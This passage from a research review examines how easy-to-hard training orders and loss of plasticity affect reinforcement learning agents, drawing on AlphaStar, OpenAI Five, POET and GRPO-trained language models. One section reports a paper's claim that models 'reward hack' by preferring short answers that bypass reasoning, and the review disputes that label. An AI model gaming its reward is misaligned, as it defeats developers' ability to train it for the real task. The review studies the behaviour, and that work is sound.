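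When the observations or the mazes changed completely, agents that kept their weights did worse than agents that started afresh. The result for replaced mazes is surprising because the new mazes were no harder and came from the same random generator, so the earlier training should have been ideal preparation. When the researchers added mazes and kept the old ones, agents with earlier training did better than fresh agents on the mazes they trained on but worse on mazes they hadn't seen. The results were similar in CoinRun, the platform game used in the work on goal misgeneralization.

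Agents with larger weights and more inactive units tended to earn less. Resetting only the final layer, which had worked for SPR, failed after all three kinds of change. One of the best treatments was to mix a tiny amount of fresh random weight into the network after every update:

new weights = (1 − β) × current weights + β × random weights.

With β at one millionth, removing half of the original weights this way would take about 690,000 updates if nothing else changed them, so the agent has time to keep relearning what it needs. The treatment also raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is closer to a curriculum than the mazes are because the agent reaches new rooms as it improves.

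These experiments show that PPO can lose plasticity when its tasks change, but the rounds didn't go from easy to hard. A fresh agent could also learn each round well in the time available, but is unlikely to do so in full football matches.

Some of what looks like plasticity loss in PPO may be a loss of exploration. A PPO agent that controls a robot usually draws each movement from a bell curve, which tends to narrow during training, so the agent tries fewer new movements. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this narrowing can also disrupt learning. Under fairly mild conditions, the expected gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the width of the curve, and the curvature of the error surface grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². Updates therefore become unstable when the curve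 is very narrow.

They tested this on a robot arm that had learned to reach for targets. After 5,000 training iterations, they locked one of its joints and continued training. When they reset only the network's σ to its starting value, the agent solved the changed task within 100 iterations. Agents without the reset adapted much less well, both in simulation and on a real arm. The old network could evidently still learn once the agent explored more.

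In a second experiment, ordinary PPO eventually collapsed when training a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction kept changing. Shrinking the learning rate along with σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled at just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for better methods. When the researchers instead made σ change as it did in an agent with a penalty on large weights, ordinary PPO did about as well as that agent. Smaller updates kept training stable, but the agent needed a wider spread of movements to adapt.

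A football agent in the simulator chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it has no σ to reset. Entropy is the nearest equivalent, but Grieco and colleagues leave the role of entropy in other methods for future work. Their results still mean that when a PPO agent stops adapting, a developer can't assume that its network has lost the ability to learn.

### Why the earlier task matters

What the agent had practised earlier mattered a great deal in the push-wall failure that Ahn and colleagues found. It shouldn't have mattered much if early training simply reduced a network's general ability to learn.

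Ahn and colleagues also checked for signs of plasticity loss during push-wall. The networks had many inactive units and a low feature rank, but by two other measures they still seemed able to learn. Four treatments designed to preserve plasticity left the success rate far below that of agents starting from scratch. Harm from a specific earlier task can therefore be hard to repair with a general treatment for plasticity loss. This matters for early shortcuts because the concern there is a specific habit.

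An experiment by Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) suggests how the content of early training could do lasting harm. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an image classifier on partly corrupted data for 700 passes and then on correct data for another 800. They varied the amount of corruption to control how useful the features from the first phase were, which they measured by retraining only the last layer on correct data.

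Features that gave about 30% accuracy in this test did little lasting harm, but those that gave about 60% markedly lowered the network's final accuracy on new images. Igl and colleagues suggest that a network replaces features that are almost useless but keeps reusing ones that are good enough, which they call legacy features, even when better ones exist. Inactive units can't be the main explanation here, because the networks with the worst early features recovered well.

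An early shortcut could leave a network with similar features. A network that has learned to look for the shortest path to the goal has learned something relevant to full matches, but it may give too little weight to where its teammates are. The comparison is limited, however. In a related experiment with the same images, the harm appeared almost entirely on images the classifier hadn't trained on, whereas the worry about curricula is that an agent does badly on the stage it is training on.

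### When a curriculum follows the agent

The most direct evidence on curricula comes from Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. They trained PPO agents on physics puzzles of three sizes, mostly for two billion steps. In their main experiments, an automatic curriculum called PLR selected puzzles to repeat based on errors in the agent's reward predictions.

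The network's weights grew with all three puzzle sizes, but most with the largest. On the largest puzzles, the feature rank also fell most, and the agent became worse at predicting which attempts would go well. PLR kept giving high priority to large puzzles that the agent rarely solved. In an adaptive curriculum, a network degraded by earlier training can therefore learn less from each puzzle and also affect which puzzles come next.

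The researchers then limited the size of the weights and had the agent predict reward as a distribution over categories instead of a single number. They left the curriculum's rule and the number of training steps unchanged. Agents solved more puzzles and earned higher returns. The gains also appeared with two other automatic curricula and when the tasks changed in sequence. On the largest puzzles, limiting the weights alone worked about as well as making both changes.

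The condition of the network can limit how much an agent benefits from a curriculum. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown that weight growth causes the decline, and limiting the weights might help PPO even without a curriculum. The experiment also can't show how much harm a long easy stage does, because it compares different learners under the same rule.

### Copying the policy into a fresh network

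A developer who can't use resets can still give the agent new weights by distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another. Igl and colleagues use this in a method called ITER. A PPO agent, the teacher, trains as usual. After a while, a student network with random weights starts training on the same batches of experience. It learns to match the teacher's action probabilities and reward predictions, and also learns directly from the rewards. The emphasis on copying gradually falls to zero. The student then replaces the teacher, and the process repeats with a new student.

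ITER needs no replay buffer and no extra steps in the simulator, though training two networks takes more computation. The student also avoids most of the teacher's training history, because it learns from a fairly competent policy from the start.

In a game where the agent crosses one to four connected rooms, ITER outperformed ordinary PPO, and its advantage was largest in layouts with more rooms. It also raised average scores on unseen levels across six video games. In one of these, Climber, scores improved on unseen levels but not on training levels, which fits the idea that the student had learned better features.

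A student that copies its teacher well will also copy an early shortcut. If the teacher nearly always rushes, so will the student. With its new weights, the student might learn more from each pass, but it won't pass more often. ITER could therefore help with plasticity loss without fixing the lack of exploration.

Ahn and colleagues use distillation differently. In their method, Reset & Distill, an agent learns each new task starting from random weights. A separate network then copies the finished policy while still training on stored examples from earlier tasks. The method beat other recent ones on long sequences of robot-arm tasks. Starting from random weights stops both bad habits and useful skills from carrying over to the agent that learns the new task. Losing those skills is acceptable only when agents can learn every task from scratch, as they could in these experiments.

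## Evidence from StarCraft, Dota and simulated walking

Large projects need to keep those skills, so they tend to continue training the same agent, along with its habits. Researchers on three projects from 2019 each described an early strategy that their agents later dropped or refined. AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2, and a system called POET trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk. None of the researchers varied how long their agents practised the early strategy, so these cases can show what got an agent past a habit, but not how much time the agent lost to it.

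### Early rushes in the AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. A player can try to win by rushing, which means attacking very early with almost everything available. A rush can beat an unprepared opponent within minutes, but a failed rush leaves the attacker with a weaker economy.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing collection of agents and frozen copies of agents that play one another. The first version played only Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, and trained for 14 days. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* reports that agents early in the league favoured very quick rushes with Photon Cannons (gun towers) or Dark Templars (cloaked fighters). Later agents gave up these risky attacks. Some built extra workers to strengthen their economy, and others sacrificed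 two units to disrupt the opponent's economy.

The rushes fit the description of an early shortcut, since they worked against weak agents and failed against stronger ones, but they didn't hold the league back for long. This doesn't show that a network can easily unlearn a rush, because new agents branched off from existing ones, and the league could have moved on by copying agents that had rushed less.

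### Why an agent abandons good strategies

In October 2019, DeepMind presented a stronger version that could play all three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg). DeepMind's second post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a "vicious cycle" in simpler forms of reinforcement learning. The agent concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. It gets little practice with the rest, so they seem less and less effective and it uses them even less.

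*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, its results get worse. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. A football agent that passes badly because it never practises passing faces the same problem.

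The researchers used human games to break this cycle. They trained a network to imitate players in 971,000 recorded matches, and every agent in the league started from such a network. During reinforcement learning, they penalised agents whose action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. They also sampled build orders (the first 20 units and buildings a player makes) from human games and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following them.

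The table shows how much each addition helped in a smaller test with one map, one race and 10 billion steps of training. The ratings are in Elo points, and a larger gap between two players means the stronger one wins more often. On this scale, a program that never acts rates 0, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent rates 418, and its "elite" one rates 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
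| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| … plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| … plus sampled human build orders | 1,540 |
| … plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| … plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the "very easy" opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the network trained to imitate humans when nothing else preserved human strategies. It added 464 points with the penalty, and 604 when the agent also practised sampled build orders. This is the project's best evidence that the agent has to keep using alternative strategies during training, even if it knows them at the start. The penalty applied to every action the agent took, so it may also have helped in other ways, perhaps by keeping updates stable.

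### Opponents that punish a weakness

The last two rows of the table add agents called exploiters. A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents, which are the ones DeepMind ultimately wanted to produce. A league exploiter trains against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shares. An exploiter can win with a crude trick because its strategy doesn't have to work against opponents who are prepared for it. Oriol Vinyals told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun that exploiters were a large part of the reason AlphaStar built careful defensive walls, since an exploiter would probably sneak through any gap.

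After an exploiter succeeds or runs out of time, the league keeps a frozen copy of it as an opponent. According to Vinyals and colleagues, main exploiters then always restart from the network trained to imitate human players, and league exploiters restart from it a quarter of the time. Such resets remove habits but keep basic skill, because the imitating network already played better than 84% of ranked humans.

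Main agents play 35% of their matches against current main agents. They play most of the rest against past players, and the more often a past player beats them, the more often they face it.

The two-action example shows how much the mix of opponents can matter. Suppose one past opponent in 50 defends like the full team and the other 49 like the weak defence. If the agent meets them all equally often, rushing scores 88% of the time and passing 50%, so the agent has no reason to stop rushing. Now suppose it meets each opponent in proportion to the square of the agent's chance of failing to score against that opponent, as TiZero does with the chance of losing. For an agent that always rushes, the one good defender then turns up in 65% of matches, and passing scores more often than rushing, 44% of the time against 35%. Exploiters are meant to supply that good defender.

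Training against past opponents also protects against forgetting. In the smaller test, agents that played only current versions of themselves were rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for agents that also played past versions. But against whichever earlier version was hardest for them to beat, they won only 46% of games on average over training, while the agents that also played past versions won 71%.

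### What the league missed

The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. The main agents also improved against a separate set of opponents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies, including a cannon rush.

Later work suggests another reason for the exploiters' decline. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar and trained it for ten days on one race. Its exploiters declined in the same way. They then tested its main agent against every agent from that league and from an improved league they had designed. The main agent won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. It still had serious weaknesses that training against its own exploiters had not corrected.

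Huang and colleagues also note that, in the replays DeepMind released, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Agents in the January league had favoured this attack early on and then dropped it. If the agents in a league stop rushing, they may get too little practice defending against rushes. However, the AlphaStar in those replays came from a different training run, so its weakness can't be traced to the January league.

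In their improved league, Huang and colleagues had some exploiters practise the build orders with which the main agent won most often, and others practise build orders it hadn't yet learned to carry out. They also trained agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewarded them for scouting. With both changes and the same computing power, the main agent's worst win rate rose from 1% to 44%.

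Some viewers doubted that AlphaStar had outgrown early attacks. One long-time StarCraft II observer argued in late 2019 that its Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The observer added that the Protoss and Terran agents were weaker against human Zerg players because they had never practised against a Zerg opponent that played for the late game.

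This is one person's reading of the public games, and the official results support only part of it. The Zerg agent had the lowest final rating, at 5,835, compared with 6,048 for Terran and 6,275 for Protoss, but it was already the lowest before the league began. Against human Zerg players, the Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games and the Terran agent won 10 of 15, no worse than their records against the other races. These samples are small, and ratings don't measure how an agent won.

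Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, found a similar narrowing when they trained a Zerg-only league using AlphaStar's approach with far less computing power. The agents kept getting stronger, but their strategies varied very little over the first five days. The researchers attributed this to insufficient exploration and the nature of games between two Zerg players.

They restored variety by training six more networks, each on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and using them as starting points for a new kind of exploiter. They also added exploiters that continued training from older agents. Five days of training on less hardware can't show what AlphaStar's Zerg agents were doing after 44 days, but the result suggests that exploiters don't guarantee variety when they all start from the same network.

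### Group fights in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero and gathers gold to make it stronger, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. The AI company OpenAI trained its team, OpenAI Five, with PPO from June 2018 to April 2019, when the team beat the world champions. OpenAI Five learned by self-play without exploiters, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

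Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that early in training the AI team preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but when its opponents avoided fights, it fell well behind, could not recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes.

The later team still relied heavily on group fights, but mainly when it was ahead. When it was behind, it avoided them and gathered resources. It also began to concentrate those resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The early strategy was a useful step because the team kept the skill of fighting together and learned when to use it. Similarly, an agent in the football example would still run at a weak defence but pass against a strong one.

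Berner and colleagues don't identify what caused the change. Self-play could have prolonged the early habit, as it could in TiZero's curriculum.

The agent's time horizon, which sets how quickly it discounts future rewards, may also have contributed. With a three-minute horizon, a reward 20 minutes away counts for about 0.1% of its value, compared with 19% for a 12-minute horizon. In a separate experiment, OpenAI took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones, the longest between six and 12 minutes. Its win rate rose. If the horizon was short early on, the team had little reason to prepare for a late battle, however much it explored. The effect may have been weaker than these figures suggest, because OpenAI also rewarded the team directly for collecting resources.

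The account of how the team played comes mostly from human players' comments. Berner and colleagues warn that the team's style is hard to analyse rigorously and probably reflects the rewards OpenAI chose.

### A second agent trained from scratch

OpenAI's engineers started with a simplified version of Dota 2 and added features over time, while also changing their code throughout the project. They used a process they called surgery to adapt the trained network to a new version and continue training, and did this more than 20 times. The network did learn simpler versions of the game first, though Berner and colleagues say they were not trying to build a perfect curriculum.

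After the win over the champions, OpenAI trained another team, called Rerun, from random weights. Rerun used the final versions of the game, network and settings from the start. It needed about 20% of the original team's computation and won more than 98% of its games against the original's final version. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, whereas the original had levelled off at a lower standard. Berner and colleagues say the run took two months, although the dates they give for it are less than four weeks apart.

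Training on simpler games may have held the original team back, through early habits or a loss of plasticity. But Rerun also avoided months of experiments with rewards and settings, and nobody altered its network partway through. It spent all its training on the final version of the game, which the original had played for only about two and a half weeks. Each kind of training was also run only once.

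The comparison also lacks a team trained without a curriculum, because Rerun learned by self-play and so faced weak opponents while it was weak. To isolate the effect of the simpler games, OpenAI would have had to train a third team with the final settings but the original order of game versions.

Heavy reuse of data is less likely than the other possible causes. Nikishin and colleagues found that it can do lasting harm, but OpenAI aimed to use each piece of data only about once. In small tests of early training, using each piece two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the team from becoming competent at all.

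Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after each major change would have lengthened the project from ten months to 40, so Rerun also doesn't show that OpenAI should have restarted training more often.

### A walker that learned to kneel

A simulated walker can keep a bad gait on flat ground because it meets no obstacles there and has no opponent that might eventually learn to beat it. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulator. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and for effort, and loses 100 points if it falls.

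POET starts with one walker on flat ground. It creates new terrains by randomly changing existing ones, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and pairs each with a copy of a walker. It regularly tests whether a walker from one terrain does better on another than the walker already there and, if so, replaces the weaker walker with a copy of the better one. In the main experiments, it trained up to 20 walkers at the same time.

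In one run, the first walker learned to move across flat ground without fully standing up. Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019), in *POET*, a shorter account of the same work, give its scores:

| Point in training | Flat ground | Low stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 400: the kneeling walker moves to the stumps | 298 | 207 |
| Iteration 1,175: the upright walker moves back | 311 | 304 |
| Iteration 2,300: after more training on flat ground | 349 | not given |

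On the stumps, the kneeling walker often stumbled at first but eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. POET then copied this upright walker back to flat ground, where it developed a faster gait. When the researchers left the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with no transfers, it reached a score of only 309.

The walker that stayed on the easy terrain remained stuck with its kneeling gait, but a copy of it lost the habit by training on harder terrain with stumps. This is nearly the reverse of crowding out. Wang and colleagues didn't train a fresh walker on the stumps for comparison, so the habit may still have slowed the copy's learning there.

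Kneeling is also a mild case, because it meets neither of the thresholds suggested earlier for an early shortcut. To meet them, it would have to score within 5% of the best known score on flat ground and more than 50% below the best recorded score on the stumps. It scored 309 on flat ground, which is 11% below the best, and 207 on the stumps, which is 32% below.

The stumps may not be the only reason the walker escaped. POET trained it with evolution strategies, which test 512 randomly altered copies of the network at each step and move the weights towards the copies that score well. The alterations shrink to a tenth of their starting size over about 2,300 steps, and return to full size whenever POET creates a new terrain or accepts a transfer. The walker on the stumps therefore searched more widely as well as facing new obstacles. A PPO agent that explores by varying its actions might not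 escape as easily.

### When a single path of terrains isn't enough

Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on difficult terrains that POET had solved. These walkers typically moved forward until they reached an obstacle and then froze, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. On terrains with wide gaps, rough ground or high stumps, the best of five runs scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively, while POET's walkers scored above 230. Direct training can therefore also leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy, much like the quitting that Vastola and colleagues found in their model.

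The researchers then tried an ordinary curriculum that led from flat ground to each difficult terrain in small random steps. A walker moved to the next terrain once it scored 200, and it could use as many training steps as POET had spent on the sequence of terrains leading to the same target. These walkers often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups.

Such a curriculum could go wrong by promoting an agent too early. The kneeling walker scored 207 when it first reached the low stumps, so a threshold of 200 would have promoted it before it learned to stand. POET also used 200 as the score at which a terrain could produce new ones, but it kept training the walker on the old terrain.

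Nobody knows how often this happened, because the comparison measured how far the walkers got, not how they moved. Wang and colleagues' broader explanation is that a fixed path may leave out a terrain where the walker would have learned a skill it needed later. The choice of target terrains also favoured POET, which had already solved them all.

POET solved none of the most difficult terrains in three runs without transfers of walkers between terrains. In runs with transfers, a walker from another terrain did better than the current one in about half of the roughly 19,000 tests per run.

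### Opponents, alternatives and time

The football curricula resemble POET's stumps more closely than AlphaStar's league, because the developer decides when the defence becomes strong enough to stop a run at the goal. In StarCraft, an agent had to discover the counter-strategy, and a developer who relies on self-play can't be sure that this will happen before the habit is well established.

An agent that starts losing also needs something better to switch to. AlphaStar had human strategies, and POET had walkers from other terrains. OpenAI Five had neither, but its developers randomised the heroes and many of their items, so it had to cope with a wide variety of games. OpenAI Five also trained for 180 days in total.

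Even the short January run of AlphaStar gave each agent up to 200 years of playing time. If habits only delay learning, as the theory of ray interference predicts, long projects would overcome some habits that shorter projects never do. Researchers also mostly publish the long projects that succeeded. A game studio that can train its agents for only a week therefore can't assume that they will drop a rush just because AlphaStar's did.

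## Language models trained from easy to hard problems

Retraining AlphaStar just to test a different order of opponents would be too expensive. A small language model can finish training in under a day, so researchers can train several copies on the same problems in different orders and compare the results. In one such experiment, a model trained from easy problems to hard ones could solve only the easiest by the end, while a copy trained on all the difficulties mixed together did far better.

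### Learning from answers a program can check

In this kind of training, the model receives a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if it is correct. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, samples several attempts at each problem. It gives attempt i, with reward r_i, the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

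GRPO makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This chance is 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is 1%, and under 1% when p is 0.1%. Hard problems therefore waste most of an untrained model's attempts. Problems a model has already mastered also waste most of its attempts, since the chance is again 8% when p is 99%. Developers order problems by difficulty to keep the model working on ones it sometimes solves.

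### Four schedules

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this. The researchers call their own method E2H Reasoner, for "easy to hard". They trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Each run used GRPO with eight attempts per problem and drew 12,800 problems over 1,600 steps. The results are averages of three runs.

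The researchers sorted the problems into four levels, trivial, easy, medium and hard, and kept a fifth, harder level for testing. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, and the four levels need one, two, four and six moves. In Countdown, it combines two to five numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. MATH, a set of school competition problems, already had difficulty ratings. Two other sets of word problems had no ratings, so the researchers had a model try each problem 20 times and sorted them by how often it failed.

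A schedule sets the probability of drawing a problem from each level at each step. The levels are numbered k = 0 to 3, t is the current step, and T is the total number of steps.

The strict schedule, an ordinary curriculum, draws from one level at a time and moves to the next at fixed steps. The balanced schedule draws from each level with probability 1/4 throughout training.

The cosine schedule gives level k the weight

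a(3 − k) + (1 − a)k, where a = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

and divides by the sum of the weights. At the start, it draws half its problems from the trivial level, a third from the easy level, a sixth from the medium level and none from the hard level. By the end, these shares have reversed.

The Gaussian schedule slides a bell curve from the trivial level to the hard one. Its weights are

exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), where x = 3(t/T)^β.

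A larger σ mixes neighbouring levels more, and a smaller β moves the curve away from the easy levels sooner. According to the formula, the centre of the curve is halfway to the hard level after 6% of training when β is 0.25, 25% when it is 0.5, and 40% when it is 0.75.

### A model that learned only the first level

The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld problems that the Llama model solved. Nobody trained it on the eight-move problems.

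| Training | 1 move | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strict | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 94.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Best Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 44.1 | 17.6 |

The strict model spent the last part of its training on six-move problems and still solved none of them. Its policy fits the definition of an early shortcut because its score was perfect in the first stage and zero in the target stage, where another schedule reached 44.1%.

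The comparison between the cosine and balanced schedules is more informative because both draw 3,200 problems from each level over a whole run and differ only in the order. In the first half of training, two-move problems made up a larger share of the cosine model's training problems than of the balanced model's, yet the cosine model never learned to solve them in any of its three runs (the average was zero). One-move problems made up about 41% of its training problems in that half, compared with 25% for the balanced model.

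Too much early practice on one-move problems could explain this. The model might have become so consistent in its answers that it stopped producing longer plans, as in the entropy collapse described earlier. GRPO would then have had no successes to reinforce in the later stages, and the model would have stayed as it was.

### The same order can help

The strict schedule's effect on hard problems varied between models. The smaller Qwen model, trained on Countdown, scored 31.5% on hard problems with the strict schedule and 18.1% with the balanced one. The strict schedule left it worse at trivial problems, at 57.7% against 96.1%, so it had lost some of its early skill by the end of training. With Llama, the balanced schedule did better on hard Countdown problems, at 47.9% against 11.2%.

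On MATH, the smaller Qwen model already solved 17.6% of the hard problems before training. The schedule made little difference to its final score, which was between 46.3% and 48.7% in every case. Llama did better on these problems with an easy-first order, reaching 34.3% with the cosine schedule and 28.0% with the strict one, compared with 22.0% with balanced mixing. The same cosine schedule had left Llama unable to solve a two-move Blocksworld problem.

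The next table gives the percentage of hard Blocksworld problems that each model solved. It lists all three Gaussian settings.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.4 |
| Strict | 5.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| Balanced | 21.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 44.1 | 53.3 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 32.9 |
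| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 3.9 |

In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues report the best of three Gaussian settings, whereas the balanced and strict schedules had only one setting each. This matters on Blocksworld, where for all three models one Gaussian setting beat balanced mixing and the other two lost to it. The best setting also varied by task. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model solved 41.0% of hard problems with the middle setting but only 18.9% with the one that had worked best on Blocksworld.

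Small gaps in the table mean little because the paper reports both 21.1% and 26.3% for the same result, the smaller Qwen model with balanced mixing.

The Gaussian rows come closest to testing how the length of the easy stage affects later learning. In every model, accuracy on hard problems fell as β rose and the schedule stayed on easy levels longer. Crowding out could explain this, but so could the reduced time on hard problems or differences in how much the three settings mix neighbouring levels.

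Time on hard problems mattered for the larger Qwen model. When it trained only on hard problems, it reached 72.4%, well above its score under any schedule, although it solved only half of the one-move problems. For that model, easier problems may have just taken up training time. The smaller Qwen model needed easier problems. When it trained on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard problems, it solved none of the hard ones, and adding trivial problems raised that to 21.1%.

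### Whether the models learned to give short answers

Parashar and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that a model can overfit to trivial tasks and come to prefer "simplistic patterns or short answers that bypass meaningful reasoning". They call this reward hacking, although the reward on the trivial level has no obvious flaw, because a one-move plan is the right answer to a one-move problem.

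The explanation is an inference from accuracy scores. The paper doesn't report how long the models' answers were or sort the wrong ones by type. The explanation would be easy to check in Blocksworld, where each plan has a definite number of moves. If the Llama model answered six-move problems with one-move plans, it had learned a shortcut, but if it wrote plans of about the right length with mistakes in them, it probably just hadn't learned to plan that far ahead.

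A further experiment suggests that the learning algorithm was partly responsible for the poor result. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards problems on which every attempt received the same reward and draws new ones, up to a limit. With the cosine schedule, the smaller Qwen model solved only 15.5% of medium Blocksworld problems when trained with GRPO, but 96.4% when trained with DAPO. Balanced mixing with DAPO reached 89.3%.

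Starting with easy problems was therefore not enough to cause the failure. DAPO stops the model from practising problems it always solves, which would weaken a shortcut. It also replaces problems the model always fails, so more of each batch contributes to learning. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It suggests that a developer who sees this kind of failure should check how many groups of attempts have identical rewards before concluding that a shortcut caused it.

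### The gap term in the error bound

Parashar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. It relies on action values. Let Q_k*(s, a) be the return an agent can expect in stage k if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With K stages, the limit has the form

error ≤ (training errors from all the stages) + Σ ‖Q_K* − Q_k*‖,

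where the sum runs over every stage before the last. The training errors come from imperfect estimates and incomplete learning. The second part measures how much the best achievable values in each earlier stage differ from those in the target stage. For each situation, it takes the action with the largest difference, and it then averages the squares of these differences over the situations that arise in the target stage and takes the square root.

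In the two-action football example, a rush is worth 0.90 in stage one and 0.05 in the target stage, a difference of 0.85. A pass is worth 0.50 in stage one and 0.40 in the target stage, a difference of 0.10. The gap term uses the larger difference, so it equals 0.85.

The term is therefore large when an early stage rewards something that fails later, which is when an early shortcut is possible. But the bound only limits the worst case. In the football example, no policy can fall short by more than 0.35, so a bound of 0.85 or more is too loose to be useful.

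The bound also can't describe crowding out, which would require a term that grows with early practice. More updates in a stage reduce one of the training errors and leave the gap term unchanged.

According to a second theorem, a curriculum needs fewer samples than training on the target task alone, under certain conditions. One input is m, how many times more samples direct training needs, which the researchers assume is greater than 1. In their three-stage example, the curriculum needs fewer samples if m is 1.8. The theorem doesn't compare a strict order with balanced mixing, the comparison that matters most for early shortcuts.

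### Both orders against uniform mixing

Nobody outside the developer of an ordinary language model knows exactly what data it was trained on before reinforcement learning began. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, avoided this problem by training a small model of 107 million parameters from scratch. Its training data consisted of artificial stories in which people give, lend, break and repair objects. The model had to work out who had an object at the end in some questions and identify a missing event in others. Two other kinds of question were about family relationships.

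The stories vary in how many events affect the object in question, from one to ten, and in how much distracting material surrounds those events, with six levels. The model first learned from 3.2 million simple stories. It then trained with GRPO on 220,000 problems that covered a wider range of difficulty. Its reward was 0 for a wrong final answer, 0.2 for a right answer with faulty reasoning, and 1 when both the answer and the reasoning were right.

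The researchers kept the problems and the total budget the same and changed only the order. One model was trained on all the difficulties mixed together, another in three stages from easy to hard, and a third in six. They ran this comparison once for the number of events and once for the amount of distraction.

Uniform mixing did best both times, and six stages did worse than three. Across all test questions, the uniform model scored 6.1 percentage points higher than the three-stage model when the stages were ordered by number of events, and 3.7 points higher when they were ordered by distraction. The largest gap was 10 points, on questions about missing events. On questions about family relationships, the schedules differed by less than one point.

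Zhu and colleagues also reversed the three-stage order. Models trained from easy to hard kept more of their gains on hard stories, while those trained from hard to easy kept more on easy stories. Neither order matched uniform mixing overall. They conclude that the most recent training has the strongest influence because no later training overwrites it. They dispute the idea that earlier problems act as scaffolding for harder ones, since uniform mixing has no scaffolding phase and still did better.

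This is evidence against strict ordering, but it doesn't fit the harm expected from early shortcuts. The easy-to-hard model lost ground mainly on the material it had practised first. If easy practice had kept it from learning what it needed later, it should have been weakest on hard stories. When the researchers filled 20% of later training with problems from earlier stages, the model improved most clearly on the easier stories.

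The overall score also counts every difficulty equally, whereas a football developer mostly cares about the final stage. A schedule with a lower overall score can still be a reasonable choice for someone who needs only the hardest task.

A weakness in the argument against scaffolding is that every model in the experiment had already learned from millions of simple stories, so the uniform schedule also followed an easy first stage.

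Zhu and colleagues suggest that E2H Reasoner and similar methods appeared to help because the total budget wasn't fixed. But Parashar and colleagues gave every schedule the same 12,800 problems, so differences in the models and tasks are a likelier explanation for the disagreement. Each schedule in the story experiment also had only one training run, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

### When easy-to-hard order should help

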